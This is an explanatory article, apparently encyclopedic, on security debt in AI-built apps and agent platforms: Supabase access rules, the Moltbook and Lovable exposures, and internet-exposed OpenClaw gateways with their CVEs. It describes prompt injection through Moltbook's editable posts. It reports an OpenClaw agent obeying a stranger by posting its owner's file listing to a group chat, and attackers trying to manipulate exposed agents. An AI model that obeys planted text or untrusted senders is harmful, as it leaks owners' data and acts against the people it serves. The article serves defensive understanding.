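# Security debt in AI agent platforms and AI-generated applications

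## What security debt is and how AI-built applications are put together

Security debt is the accumulated unfixed security flaws in released software. A flaw can be a coding error or a wrong setting, such as one that lets anyone query a database. The term is older than AI coding tools, but those tools have made the debt much easier to accumulate. Someone who cannot program can now describe an application to an AI and have it online the same day, storing other people's messages and personal records.

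Much of this software comes from app builders, services such as Lovable, Replit and Base44 that turn a description into a hosted application. Agent platforms are related products that run, host or connect AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to act through a user's accounts, for example by sending email in the user's name.

### From technical debt to security debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992, in a report on a portfolio-management program called WyCash. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote, in a passage that Geer and Wysopal (2013) quote in *Security Debt*. A little debt speeds development if the team promptly rewrites the code. Otherwise, the team pays interest in time lost to code that is not quite right. Cunningham later objected to reading this as permission to write bad code and clean it up afterwards.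 In a video that Kim and Wang transcribed in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he said that code should reflect the programmer's best understanding at the time, so that it is clean enough to rework when that understanding improves.

Chris Wysopal, the chief technology officer of the software-testing company Veracode, applied the idea to security. In *A Financial Model for Application Security Debt* (2011), he calculated the debt as expected loss, which is the likelihood of a breach multiplied by its cost. For a financial firm with 100,000 customer records, he assumed a 15.5% yearly chance of a breach through one common class of database flaw and a cost of $248 per record, which gives about $3.8 million a year. He admitted that the inputs, which came from industry surveys, were "a little tenuous".

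A reply the same year, Shostack + Friends' *Fixes to Wysopal's Application Security Debt Metric* (2011), argued that Wysopal had calculated the interest on the debt, which is the cost of breaches, instead of the principal, which is the cost of repairing the software. Principal is fairly easy to estimate. If a project cost $1 million, and its managers have an 80% chance of choosing minor fixes (10% of the original cost), a 15% chance of choosing a substantial rewrite (50%) and a 5% chance of doing nothing, the expected principal is $155,000. Interest is much harder to estimate, partly because risk is not proportional to the number of flaws. An application with five flaws of one kind may be no more likely to suffer a breach than an application with one, since an attacker needs only one. This objection is especially relevant to small AI-built applications, where a single missing rule can open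 the whole database.

Industry now often uses the term more narrowly. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) counts only known vulnerabilities that have stayed unresolved for more than a year, and finds them in 82% of organizations. This definition suits a company with scanning tools and a backlog, but it leaves out flaws in a three-week-old application that no one has scanned. The broader definition counts every flaw from the day it ships, so it fits AI-built software better.

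Some security debt is on public record. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, often published with a severity score, called a CVSS score, from 0 to 10. Researchers who find a flaw commonly practise coordinated disclosure, reporting it privately to whoever can fix it and publishing after a fix or a deadline.

### Where the comparison with a loan fails

In Cunningham's version of technical debt, the team that takes on the debt also bears the consequences, because its own work slows down. With security debt, the consequences can fall on others. Wysopal observed in 2011 that software vendors have no breach costs of their own, so they have passed most of their debt to their customers. Geer and Wysopal added that a vulnerability resembles a debt note bought by an enemy, who can demand repayment at the worst possible moment, though in that analogy the debtor is still the one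 harmed.

When an application stores strangers' data, the loss from its security debt often falls on people who did not take on that debt. A woman who types her address into a booking form does not benefit from the time the builder saved by skipping a review. She cannot see how large the debt is, and she cannot repay it because only the application's owner can change its settings. Fixing the flaw also differs from repaying a loan, because it stops further leaks but does not recover data that someone has already copied.

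A financial borrower also generally knows that a loan exists, but the builder of an AI-generated application may not know about its security debt. The company hosting the database may consider security the builder's responsibility. Supabase (2026), one of the main hosts, says that "Application-level security remains the responsibility of each customer." That customer may never have heard of a database rule. The debt metaphor still fits only in its timing, since the builder gains speed at first and faces the consequences later.

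### What counts as vibe coding

Vibe coding is building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code largely unreviewed. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a social media post in early February 2025. He described accepting every change the AI proposed, no longer reading the changes, and pasting error messages back in without comment until the errors went away. He called this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

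Within weeks people were using "vibe coding" for any programming with AI. The programmer Simon Willison objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025), arguing that the test is whether a person reviews the code. If an AI wrote every line but a developer then read it, tested it and could explain it to somebody else, he considers the result ordinary software development. His rule for production work was to commit no code that he could not explain. Vibe-coded software therefore tends to fail Cunningham's condition for sensible borrowing from the start, because there may be no human understanding for the code to reflect.

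Code review leaves few traces, so it is hard for researchers to measure. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) classes a project as vibe-coded if an AI made its first commit (a saved set of changes) and wrote at least 90% of both its commits and its lines. This definition doesn't cover whether anyone reviewed the code, so a careful engineer who checks everything but lets the agent commit the work would count as a vibe coder.

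The boundary has also become less clear in practice. A year after "vibe coding", Karpathy offered a second term, "agentic engineering", which Delve's *Agentic engineering solves the vibe coding problem in workplaces* presents as AI coding with more structure and oversight. But in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he had stopped reviewing every line of even his production code because the agents kept getting routine tasks right. He worried that each success made him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment. He still judged vibe coding by whose data is at stake, considering it fine for a personal tool but "grossly irresponsible" for software built for other people.

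In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) treat security flaws as one part of the technical debt that builds up after a fast start. In one of their projects, an AI regenerated a single service and changed how it checked logins, which caused authorization failures in the services that depended on it. This mistake was noticeable because things stopped working, but a change that lets too many people in produces no error message.

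### The parts of an ordinary application

A small application that lets a shop's customers write to the staff has two main parts. The browser code draws the screens and sends requests. It runs on the visitor's device, where any visitor can read it, so it cannot safely contain secrets. The backend service is a hosted database and login system, such as Supabase or Google's Firebase, that the browser code can call directly.

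In an older and still common design, the browser reaches the database through the owner's server, where a programmer writes the access checks. Letting the browser call the database directly saves building that server, but the database's own rules must then protect the data. If nobody writes those rules, there may be no other check.

Every request carries a key that identifies the application. Supabase's *API keys* describes two kinds. The publishable key gives only limited access and is meant to be visible in the browser, so finding one in a web page is not in itself a leak. It is safe, however, only if the database rules behind it are right. The secret key bypasses the rules that protect individual records, so it belongs only on machines that the owner controls. (Older projects call these the anon key and the service_role key, names that appear in many incident reports.) A secret key in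 a web page is a serious leak, and so is an access token, which is a credential from some other service, such as an email provider, that gives its holder the owner's access.

Login, or authentication, checks who a user is, which the key does not do. Authorization separately checks what that user may do. Supabase's *Row Level Security* describes two stages of authorization in a database of this kind. Grants first decide whether a class of caller, such as signed-out visitors, may read, add, change or delete anything in a table. Row-level security then applies a set of database rules, called policies, that decide which records each user may read or change. A policy works like an extra condition attached to every request, for example "only rows that belong to the person asking".

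Suppose the messages table holds two rows, one from Ana and one from Ben, and that the grants are the broad ones that existing Supabase projects give to new tables automatically. What each caller can read then depends on the second stage:

| Row-level security on the messages table | Stranger with the publishable key, not signed in | Ben, signed in | Holder of the secret key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
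| Off | Ana's and Ben's | Ana's and Ben's | Ana's and Ben's |
| On, with no policies | Nothing | Nothing | Ana's and Ben's |
| On, any signed-in user may read | Nothing | Ana's and Ben's | Ana's and Ben's |
| On, only the message's owner may read | Nothing | Ben's only | Ana's and Ben's |

Data is exposed when a stranger can read or change it without permission, whether or not anyone is known to have misused it. With row-level security off, both messages are exposed, even if the application has a login screen. The broad grants let a stranger change or delete the messages as well as read them.

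Turning the feature on without writing a policy is safe, but the application stops showing messages, and a builder in a hurry may fix that with the loosest policy that works, such as the third setting. That setting has authentication but no useful authorization, so if anyone can register, a stranger can read Ana's message by creating an account. Only the last setting does what Ana would expect, though a real shop would need another policy for its staff. None of the settings restrict someone who has the secret key.

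These mistakes are easy to ship because the screen can look the same under three of the four settings, so clicking through the application won't reveal the difference. If the browser code asks only for Ben's messages, Ben sees only his own, even when the database would return Ana's to a caller who asked for them. Supabase recommends automated tests of both what the policies allow and what they refuse, for signed-in and signed-out callers, and warns that until those tests pass, the owner does not know whether the policies work. Even with correct policies, data can be exposed through a view, which is a saved query over a table, because a view ignores that table's policies by default.

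### What an agent platform adds

An agent platform usually has the same parts as an AI-built application (browser code, a database and logins) and can fail in the same ways. Its failures are worse because of what the database contains.

An agent that manages someone's email and calendar needs access to both, so the platform typically stores an access token for each. The missing rule that exposes messages in the shop application can expose these tokens on an agent platform. Someone who obtains them can get into accounts at other companies, even if those companies' own settings are all correct. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed credentials along with private messages in early 2026.

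Platforms also tend to keep the messages between users and agents. People give an assistant information that they would not put in a web form, and they sometimes paste in passwords or keys, so a message history can contain credentials that no one meant to store.

A stranger who can control an agent may be able to send mail, move files or buy goods in the user's name, while one who can read a shop's database only gains information. Permission to change records also matters more with an agent, because it may treat text in its database as instructions, and anyone who can edit that text can influence what the agent does next.

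### How much of this software exists

Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day as of early 2026, according to Deng and colleagues. Many of those applications are presumably experiments that no one else will ever open. The study's sample of 9,041 open-source projects made with Lovable or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives some idea of how many are put online. It included 8,695 web applications, of which 984, or about 11%, were live on the public internet.

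If that share held for everything made on Lovable, there would be roughly 11,000 new public applications a day. The true share could well be lower, since the sample included only projects with documentation and at least ten commits, which screens out the most casual attempts. Even a tenth of that number would be far more than any group of human reviewers could read.

Agents also create many of the databases behind such applications. In December 2026, Knight (2026) reported in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, based on an interview with two Supabase executives, that agents create about 60% of the databases on the company's platform. Their share of applications with real users could be quite different, because the figure counts databases and agents abandon some of theirs soon after a task ends. An abandoned database can still hold personal data, though, and is less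 likely to have an owner who will notice a warning. One of the executives, Harold Giménez, described the difficulty as how to secure everything "if there's no human looking at this".

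## Databases that anyone could read

Applications built with AI most often expose data because their database access rules are missing or too loose. The publishable key is meant to be visible, but without adequate rules, any visitor can use it to request everyone's records.

### How the rules go missing

In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, found that he could read the email addresses of about 500 people who had used Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. He could read them because the table of users had no row-level security. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Palmer writes that he first blamed the database key. People tend to make this mistake because the key is visible. Hiding it would not have helped, since the browser needs the key to reach the database.

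Tables often lack access rules because of how they were created. Supabase turns on row-level security for tables created through its dashboard. Coding agents and other tools often create tables another way, and Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, warns that those tables can miss this protection. An agent can then produce a working application without restricting anyone's access to its tables. Supabase has since tightened its settings for new tables, but existing tables keep the access they had.

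A database can also have access rules that are wrong. When Palmer went back to Linkable in May 2025, the site seemed to restrict signed-in users but not signed-out ones. He added a record that marked his own order as paid without paying. The owner could have tested the site as a signed-in customer without noticing the flaw.

A subtler mistake arises because row-level security controls access to rows, not columns. Abbi Labs' *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?* (2026) describes a profiles table that the owner deliberately makes public so the site can show usernames and pictures. If the same table also holds email addresses and phone numbers, anyone can read those too, even though the site never displays them. The fix is to move the private fields to a second table where users can read only their own row.

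### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, launched in late January 2026. It became famous within days, partly because Karpathy called what was happening there "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Its founder said publicly that he had not written any of the code.

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, looked at the site as ordinary visitors would. Within minutes they had found the publishable key and learned that the database behind it had no row-level security. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* puts the total at about 4.75 million exposed records, including:

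- about 1.5 million tokens, one for each registered agent, any of which let its holder post and send messages as that agent;
- about 35,000 email addresses;
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for other services, such as OpenAI's.

A thief could use the agents' tokens to hijack accounts on Moltbook, including those of the best-known agents, but the tokens did not work anywhere else. The private messages also contained keys to other services. Someone who copied an OpenAI key could run up charges on its owner's account. The people who shared those keys assumed that the messages were private.

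Strangers could also change what was in the database, which Wiz confirmed by editing a live post. Because Moltbook's readers were agents, this made the site open to prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an agent will read. An attacker could have added instructions to a popular post, and every agent that opened it would have read them as coming from an author it had reason to follow. The potential harm depended on what else each agent had permission to do, such as handling its owner's email. Wiz did not report that anyone had tried this, but it pointed out that nobody could verify the posts, votes or scores from while the database was open.

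The Moltbook team responded quickly, and it still took four fixes to close the database:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 31, 22:06 | Wiz reports that anyone can read the table of agents |
| 23:29 | First fix closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| February 1, 00:13 | Second fix closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that a stranger can still edit posts |
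| 00:44 | Third fix blocks the editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one of them with 29,631 email addresses from a waiting list |
| 01:00 | Fourth fix closes the remaining tables |

Wiz traced the whole incident to "a single Supabase configuration setting", which is true of the cause but makes the repair sound simpler than it was. Row-level security is a separate setting on each table, and permission to read is separate from permission to change. The team closed the tables that Wiz had named, then the next group, and the posts remained editable because they were supposed to be readable and so did not look like a problem. An owner who responds to a report by fixing only what the report names can easily leave the rest open. (The third fix worked well enough that the Wiz researcher could not undo his own test edit, and the Moltbook team had to delete the post.)

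The last fix came less than three hours after the report, but that speed doesn't show how many people had already found the hole. Jameson O'Reilly, another security researcher, independently discovered the same misconfiguration either before the report or at about the same time, and the news site 404 Media reported it.

The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, roughly 88 each. Moltbook had no limit on how fast anyone could register agents and no way to check that an "agent" was a program and not a person typing. Much of what looked like a society of machines was therefore a fairly small number of people running large groups of bots. The 1.5 million tokens were real credentials, but the number of people who could lose something was closer to the number of email addresses. That number is also a little uncertain, since the owners and the waiting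 list together come to more than 46,000 entries. Presumably some people were on both lists, or some owners had given no address.

### The same failure on Firebase

Most of these incidents involve Supabase because app builders so often connect to it, but the same failure occurs on other platforms. In January 2026 a researcher found that he could read the stored conversations of Chat & Ask AI, a popular phone app from Codeway that passes users' questions to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The app kept its data on Google's Firebase. According to 404 Media, which broke the story, the database's rules gave access to any authenticated user, and anyone could easily authenticate.

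This is the third setting in the shop example, which lets any signed-in user read everything. Codeway was an established app publisher, so the mistake isn't limited to novices or AI-generated code. It was serious because the app had kept users' full conversation histories, with dates.

Published counts of the exposure differ. 404 Media reported about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, while Firehound, a public register of leaking phone apps, listed about 406 million records from more than 18 million users. Firehound's first figure is probably higher partly because a record could be a user's profile or settings as well as a message. That does not explain why Firehound listed fewer users. The two counts may come from different dates, or one may include accounts that never sent a message. Both count what a stranger could have reached, not what anyone took. The researcher told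 404 Media that he had analyzed a sample of about 60,000 users and a million messages.

### Three attempts to measure how common it is

Three groups have scanned large numbers of live sites to measure how often the mistake happens, and their headline rates range from about 5% to about 71%.

Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, ran the earliest scan on March 21, 2025, the day after Palmer found the hole in Linkable. They scanned 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase, and could get the full list because the showcase site lacked row-level security too. Their script loaded each homepage, noted which outside services the page contacted, and tested whether any of them would return a whole table to an unauthorized user. It found 303 such openings on 170 sites. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and developers' keys for other services. The following month, an engineer at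 Palantir independently found the same problem and posted about it publicly after retrieving people's debts and home addresses. The flaw now has a CVE record with a severity of 9.3, though INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) includes Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

For a larger study, *Everything Everywhere*, published in September 2026, another security company, UpGuard, compiled a list of about 300,000 websites that showed signs of using Supabase. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, the list came from BuiltWith, a service that identifies the technology behind websites, and Google's public data on the sites that Chrome users visit. UpGuard then checked whether a stranger could read a table named "users" in each database. If there was no such table, it could sometimes find another one to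 check. It found readable tables in 16,326 databases, and 9,104 of those databases appeared to hold personal data.

In November 2026 the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field published *Lovable: Many Apps Expose Sensitive Data*, a study conducted with the German newspaper Handelsblatt. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the firm's method. The firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, from December 2025 to September 2026, and examined the 34,545 that stored data in Supabase. Of those, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. The records included email addresses on 7,403 sites.

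| Scan | Sample | What counted as a hit | Hits | Share of sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase | A request made by the homepage could return a whole table | 170 | 10.3% |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites with signs of Supabase | A stranger could read a "users" table, or sometimes another table | 16,326 | 5.4% |
| The same, with signs of personal data | | Field names suggested personal data | 9,104 | 3.0% |
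| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | The page sent database records before any login | 24,664 | 71% |
| The same, with email addresses | | The records included an email address | 7,403 | 21% |

These figures do not show that Lovable applications became seven times worse between 2025 and 2026, or that they are thirteen times worse than Supabase sites in general.

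The samples are very different. Palmer's came from a showcase, which presumably held the more polished projects. UpGuard's included anything built on Supabase, from professional teams' work to someone's first attempt at prompting. It also leaned toward sites that people visit, because some of its list came from browser traffic. Crissy Field's came from what Common Crawl had archived, and the firm says the sample does not represent all Lovable applications.

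Another problem is that Palmer divided by all 1,645 projects in the showcase, not only those with a database. In Crissy Field's data, about 22% of Lovable projects used Supabase. At that rate, only about 360 showcase projects could have failed in this way, and the 170 that did would be nearly half of them. Showcase projects were probably more elaborate than average and used a database more often, so the real failure rate among projects with a database was likely between 10% and 48%.

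The tests differ even more than the samples, and they can flag a safe site or miss an exposed one. Suppose a restaurant's site loads its menu from a database and stores bookings in another table, and the owner has correctly opened the menu to everyone and closed the bookings. Crissy Field's broadest count would include this site because the page sends menu records to every visitor. Palmer's script would probably flag it too, because a stranger can fetch the complete menu, but UpGuard's test would not. Now suppose the owner types the menu into the page and leaves the bookings table with no rules, which exposes every customer's name and phone number. Palmer's test and Crissy Field's first count would both miss this because the homepage makes no request to the database, and UpGuard's could miss it because there is no table of users.

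UpGuard's test is the least likely to mistake a deliberately public table for a leak, because few site owners intend to publish a list of their users. But it also misses many leaks. Moltbook, for instance, stored people's records in a table called "owners", which a check for "users" alone would not have found. UpGuard's 5.4% is therefore probably a low estimate for the sites it sampled.

Smaller scans vary just as widely. Cornelißen recalls that in May 2026 Christopher Helm found almost half of the Supabase databases open in a check of 670 German websites. Symbiotic Security's *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps* reports fully readable tables on only 39 sites (3.6%), but reports that a stranger could delete records on 172. It would be strange for so many more owners to allow deletion than reading. One possible explanation is that a database with row-level security enabled can accept a delete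 request but delete nothing, because the rules leave the caller no rows to act on. A scanner that counts accepted requests, and rightly avoids deleting real data to check, would then report some well-protected sites as open.

Apart from Palmer, everyone who ran these scans works for a firm that sells security products or could gain business from the findings, and Palmer's employer competed with the company he was examining. These interests don't justify dismissing the counts, which rest on responses from real databases, but they are a reason to check what each firm chose to count, because the broadest definition always gives the most alarming percentage.

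### Which readable records are leaks

Crissy Field's 71% mostly measures how many pages show database content to visitors, which blogs, shops and events calendars do by design. The firm's count of 7,403 sites with email addresses is closer to a measure of harm, but Crissy Field warns against treating it as a confirmed rate of leaks, since some of the addresses are public contact details or test data. The 30% reported in coverage of the study is these sites' share of the 24,664 that returned records. They make up 21% of all the Supabase projects examined and under 5% of all the Lovable projects the firm found.

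Journalists and bloggers sometimes confused these numbers. Dobler (2026), in *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen*, led with the 7,403 sites. MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026) described all 24,664 as having open databases, which counts every public menu and product list as a breach. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, reported about 4,000 leaking applications, which matches none of the counts above.

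UpGuard judged what most of the 16,326 databases held from their table structures and field names, rather than downloading the contents of every one. A field named "date_of_birth" is good evidence that an application was designed to store birthdays, but weaker evidence that it holds any real person's birthday, because an abandoned prototype may contain only invented customers. Using the same method, UpGuard found that a smaller share of the databases might hold passwords or login tokens, and that a few had fields resembling card details.

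To find out whether the problem affected real people, UpGuard examined a few databases more closely. Antipov lists what it found:

- A service for creators of adult content exposed 65,467 users, with names, dates of birth, details from identity documents and payment information, along with more than 100,000 private messages.
- A service that receives one-time login codes exposed more than 100,000 text messages, some of them ordinary conversations between people who had nothing to do with the service.
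- A car-parking service exposed more than 100,000 customers, with their license plates, their history of visits and the staff's notes about them.
- A company that helps people move to Canada exposed nearly 5,000 customer records, including 884 passwords stored as plain text.
- A database connected to an African country's consular service exposed the personal details and addresses of 25,000 people, including where some of them were staying temporarily.

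Crissy Field found comparable material on Lovable sites, including more than 80,000 profiles from a forum, more than 200,000 chat messages, over 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that one business had sent to its customers. The firm made only read requests and did not download whole databases, so the affected collections may be larger than these totals.

These confirmed cases are better evidence of harm than any of the percentages. Nobody publishes passport numbers or strangers' text messages on purpose, so the rules were clearly wrong. The cases also show that a project's size is a poor guide to the harm a leak could do. For example, a burglar or a stalker could use records from a parking company's booking tool to learn when a particular car is away from home.

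A scan can show that a stranger could read a table on the day of the test, but not who read it earlier. Handelsblatt, which received its first tips in August 2026, reported that data thieves could have been exploiting the open Lovable databases for at least a year.

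## Personal agents left reachable from the internet

People who run an AI agent on their own computer have to do work that a hosting company would otherwise do, such as deciding who can connect to it. The best-documented of these agents is OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns about the name's resemblance to "Claude", and it became OpenClaw by the end of that week. Reports about it use all three names.

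Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026) reports that OpenClaw spread quickly, gaining more than 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks. Users posted photographs of the stacks of Mac minis they had set up for it, according to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*, although its creator, Steinberger, said that a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, was enough.

### What the agent can do and what it stores

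OpenClaw connects a language model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, so its owner can text it instructions. It can run commands on the computer, read and write files, operate a web browser and send messages. A central program called the gateway links the apps, the model and these tools. The owner manages the gateway through a web page called the control panel.

OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), the project's documentation from January 25, lists what the gateway keeps on disk, including keys for AI services, credentials for the messaging apps, and transcripts of the owner's conversations, which can include the contents of files the agent has read. Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, found that the gateway stored keys as plain text and sent them, unredacted, to anyone it accepted as the owner. A stranger whom the gateway accepted as the owner could take over the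 connected accounts as well as the computer.

The maintainers wrote that no setup was perfectly secure, and that most failures amounted to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." On the first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to list everything in its owner's home folder, and it posted the list to a group chat. By default, the agent ignored direct messages from unknown people until the owner approved them. This protected the messaging apps but not the control panel, which was a separate way to reach the agent.

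### How strangers could reach the gateway

Published accounts disagree about why so many control panels were reachable. Techzine and SiliconANGLE (2026) both reported a finding by the security company SecurityScorecard that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default. But according to the January documentation, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on by default. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, also describes a local-only default.

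The documentation settles the matter for ordinary installations, but containers are an exception. A container is a package that runs a program in its own isolated environment, and containers are common on rented servers. OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, part of the current documentation, explains that a gateway in a container accepts connections on all its network interfaces because forwarded traffic could not otherwise get in. Whether the public can reach the gateway depends on what the owner has forwarded. OpenClaw's *Security*, the current version of the January page, describes this exception as deliberate. SecurityScorecard may have been describing container installations.

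Most other owners had to change something before a stranger could connect. They often had a good reason, such as wanting to use the control panel away from home. Some set the gateway to accept outside connections. Others used a reverse proxy, a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it to another program on the same machine.

OpenClaw's gateway assumed that a request from its own computer came from the owner. But when a reverse proxy, a standard way to publish a web service, passed on a stranger's request, the request appeared to come from the same computer, so the gateway trusted it.

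Missing passwords made this worse. Until late January, the gateway required a password or token only if the owner had set one. The setup wizard had started to generate a token automatically, but owners who skipped the wizard could still have no token. A local-only gateway without a token was open to any program on the same machine, and to anyone on the internet if it sat behind a badly configured proxy.

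Fogel and Cohen traced the fixes for both problems to January 26. Jamieson O'Reilly, who also found Moltbook's open database, had reported the proxy problem. OpenClaw (2026) announced in the release notes for version 2026.1.29, released on January 30, that the gateway would no longer run without authentication. Current versions also will not start on a non-local address without authentication, and they reject login requests from a proxy the owner has not configured.

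These changes protect only people who update. Techzine reported in February that most of the installations SecurityScorecard had found were running older versions.

### How many installations were reachable

Most of the counts come from services such as Censys, Shodan and ZoomEye, which contact addresses across the internet and record what responds. HackingPassion describes O'Reilly's early Shodan search. The security company Straiker searched Shodan and ZoomEye around the time of the first name change. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported what the security-ratings company Bitsight saw over 13 days.

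Constantinescu (2026) noted in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that SecurityScorecard's February total rose so fast that news reports were soon out of date. The later figures are secondhand. The March count comes from longform.social, which attributes it to Censys, and the spring figure comes from Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026).

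| Date (2026) | Installations | Basis of the count | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Over 1,800 | Control panels listed on Shodan | O'Reilly, in HackingPassion |
| Around late January | 4,211 | Control panels listed on Shodan | Straiker |
| Around late January | 333 | Control panels listed on ZoomEye | Straiker |
| January 31 | 21,639 | Web pages with the control panel's title | Censys |
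| January 27 to February 8 | Over 30,000 | Everything seen during the period | Cruz |
| February 9 | 28,663 | Internet addresses with a control panel | SecurityScorecard, in SiliconANGLE |
| By February 12 | Over 135,000 | Installations facing the internet | SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu |
| March 31 | 63,070 | Live installations, recognized by their responses | Censys, in longform.social |
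| Published in May | About 245,000 | Publicly accessible servers | Clawspiral |

Some of the early growth was real. Censys's count rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. But the count also depends heavily on the tool. Straiker found more than twelve times as many installations on Shodan as on ZoomEye. The services cover different parts of the internet and recognize software by different signs. Censys, for example, looked for page titles containing the two older names, so it would have missed any panel that already showed the new one.

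The total also depends on how long the count runs. A count over 13 days includes machines that were online for only an afternoon, and can include the same machine twice if its address changes. Constantinescu describes SecurityScorecard's figure of 135,000 as a sharp jump from earlier counts reported the same day. Installations are unlikely to have multiplied that quickly, so the company was probably finding more of those that already existed.

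The counts support a total in the tens of thousands by early February, but the later trend is unclear. Censys's count almost tripled between January and March. longform.social describes a fall of about 53% from February to March, but it compares SecurityScorecard's February count with Censys's March count. The spring figure of 245,000 could reflect further growth or just a broader search.

These totals count installations reachable from the internet, not just those that anyone could control. Security companies usually call them all "exposed", but Censys found that most of the ones it could see required a token. Of the panels O'Reilly found, eight were completely open, 47 had working authentication, and the rest were somewhere in between. Bitdefender reported that many installations were properly secured, but a few let strangers run commands on the computer, in some cases with elevated privileges.

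SecurityScorecard also flagged 12,812 installations as vulnerable to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run commands on them from elsewhere. SiliconANGLE reported that 63% of observed deployments were exploitable. Since 12,812 is about 45% of the 28,663 addresses, the 63% must be a share of a different total. SecurityScorecard presumably relied largely on version numbers, because testing each flaw would have meant breaking in. An outdated version is a risk, but some of the known flaws work only if the owner clicks a link.

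Attackers began probing a decoy gateway within minutes of Fogel and Cohen, who work for the AI security company Pillar Security, setting it up. Some tried to manipulate the language model, while others tried to get keys and conversations directly from the gateway, sometimes using methods suited to older versions. The traffic Fogel and Cohen listed came from only seven addresses, one of which sent 67% of it, so this looks more like a few persistent scanners than a mass campaign. A decoy also cannot show how often the same attempts succeeded elsewhere. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but that does not establish that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

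### Flaws in the software

Keeping the gateway local and setting a token did not protect against every flaw. The best-known one, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker steal the owner's token if the owner clicked a malicious link. The control panel sent the token to whatever gateway address the link supplied. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the attack worked even on local-only installations because the owner's browser made the connection. The attacker could then change the agent's settings and run commands.

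Researchers at the security company DepthFirst found the flaw in late January. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the maintainers released the fix shortly before the first public report on February 3.

OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) describes a later flaw that let a caller skip the separate check on their device, because the software checked that a token was present but not that it was valid. In April the security company Cyera disclosed four more flaws, which attackers could combine to steal credentials and leave a lasting backdoor. The maintainers fixed all four in version 2026.4.22, along with a less serious leak of settings described in OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026).

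| Type of flaw | Identifier | Severity | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of the owner's token through a link | CVE-2026-25253 | 8.8 | 2026.1.29 |
| Unintended commands through the Mac app | CVE-2026-25157 | 7.8 | 2026.1.29 |
| Escape from the sandbox, the isolated area for running commands | CVE-2026-24763 | 8.8 | 2026.1.29 |
| Device check that a caller could skip | CVE-2026-28472 | 9.8 | 2026.2.2 |
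| Writing files outside the sandbox | CVE-2026-44112 | 9.6 | 2026.4.22 |
| Mismatch between checking a command and running it | CVE-2026-44115 | 8.8 | 2026.4.22 |
| Some settings readable without a token | GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v | 6.9 | 2026.4.22 |

Clawspiral calls all four of Cyera's flaws critical, though a score of 8.8 counts as high, one level below. (The 6.9 uses a newer version of the scoring system, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.)

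In several of these flaws, the software checked one thing and then acted on another. The security company Trail of Bits found the same pattern when it audited OpenClaw with help from OpenAI's coding model. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. The maintainers fixed the actionable ones in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

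The auditors also found that permissions did not always carry over correctly from one step of an agent's task to the next. Long tasks create a related problem, because the owner may withdraw access while the agent is still working. Checking permission once at the start is usually enough for an ordinary web request, which is over in a moment, but an agent may run for hours, so the software has to keep checking.

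Other risks come from OpenClaw's design. The token for the gateway's web interface gives its holder full control, and the current documentation recommends separate gateways for people who do not trust one another. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), a July advisory about a way the gateway's credentials could leak, restates that OpenClaw trusts authenticated operators and installed plugins. A malicious plugin therefore gives an attacker access once the owner installs it, without exploiting any flaw in OpenClaw.

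### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

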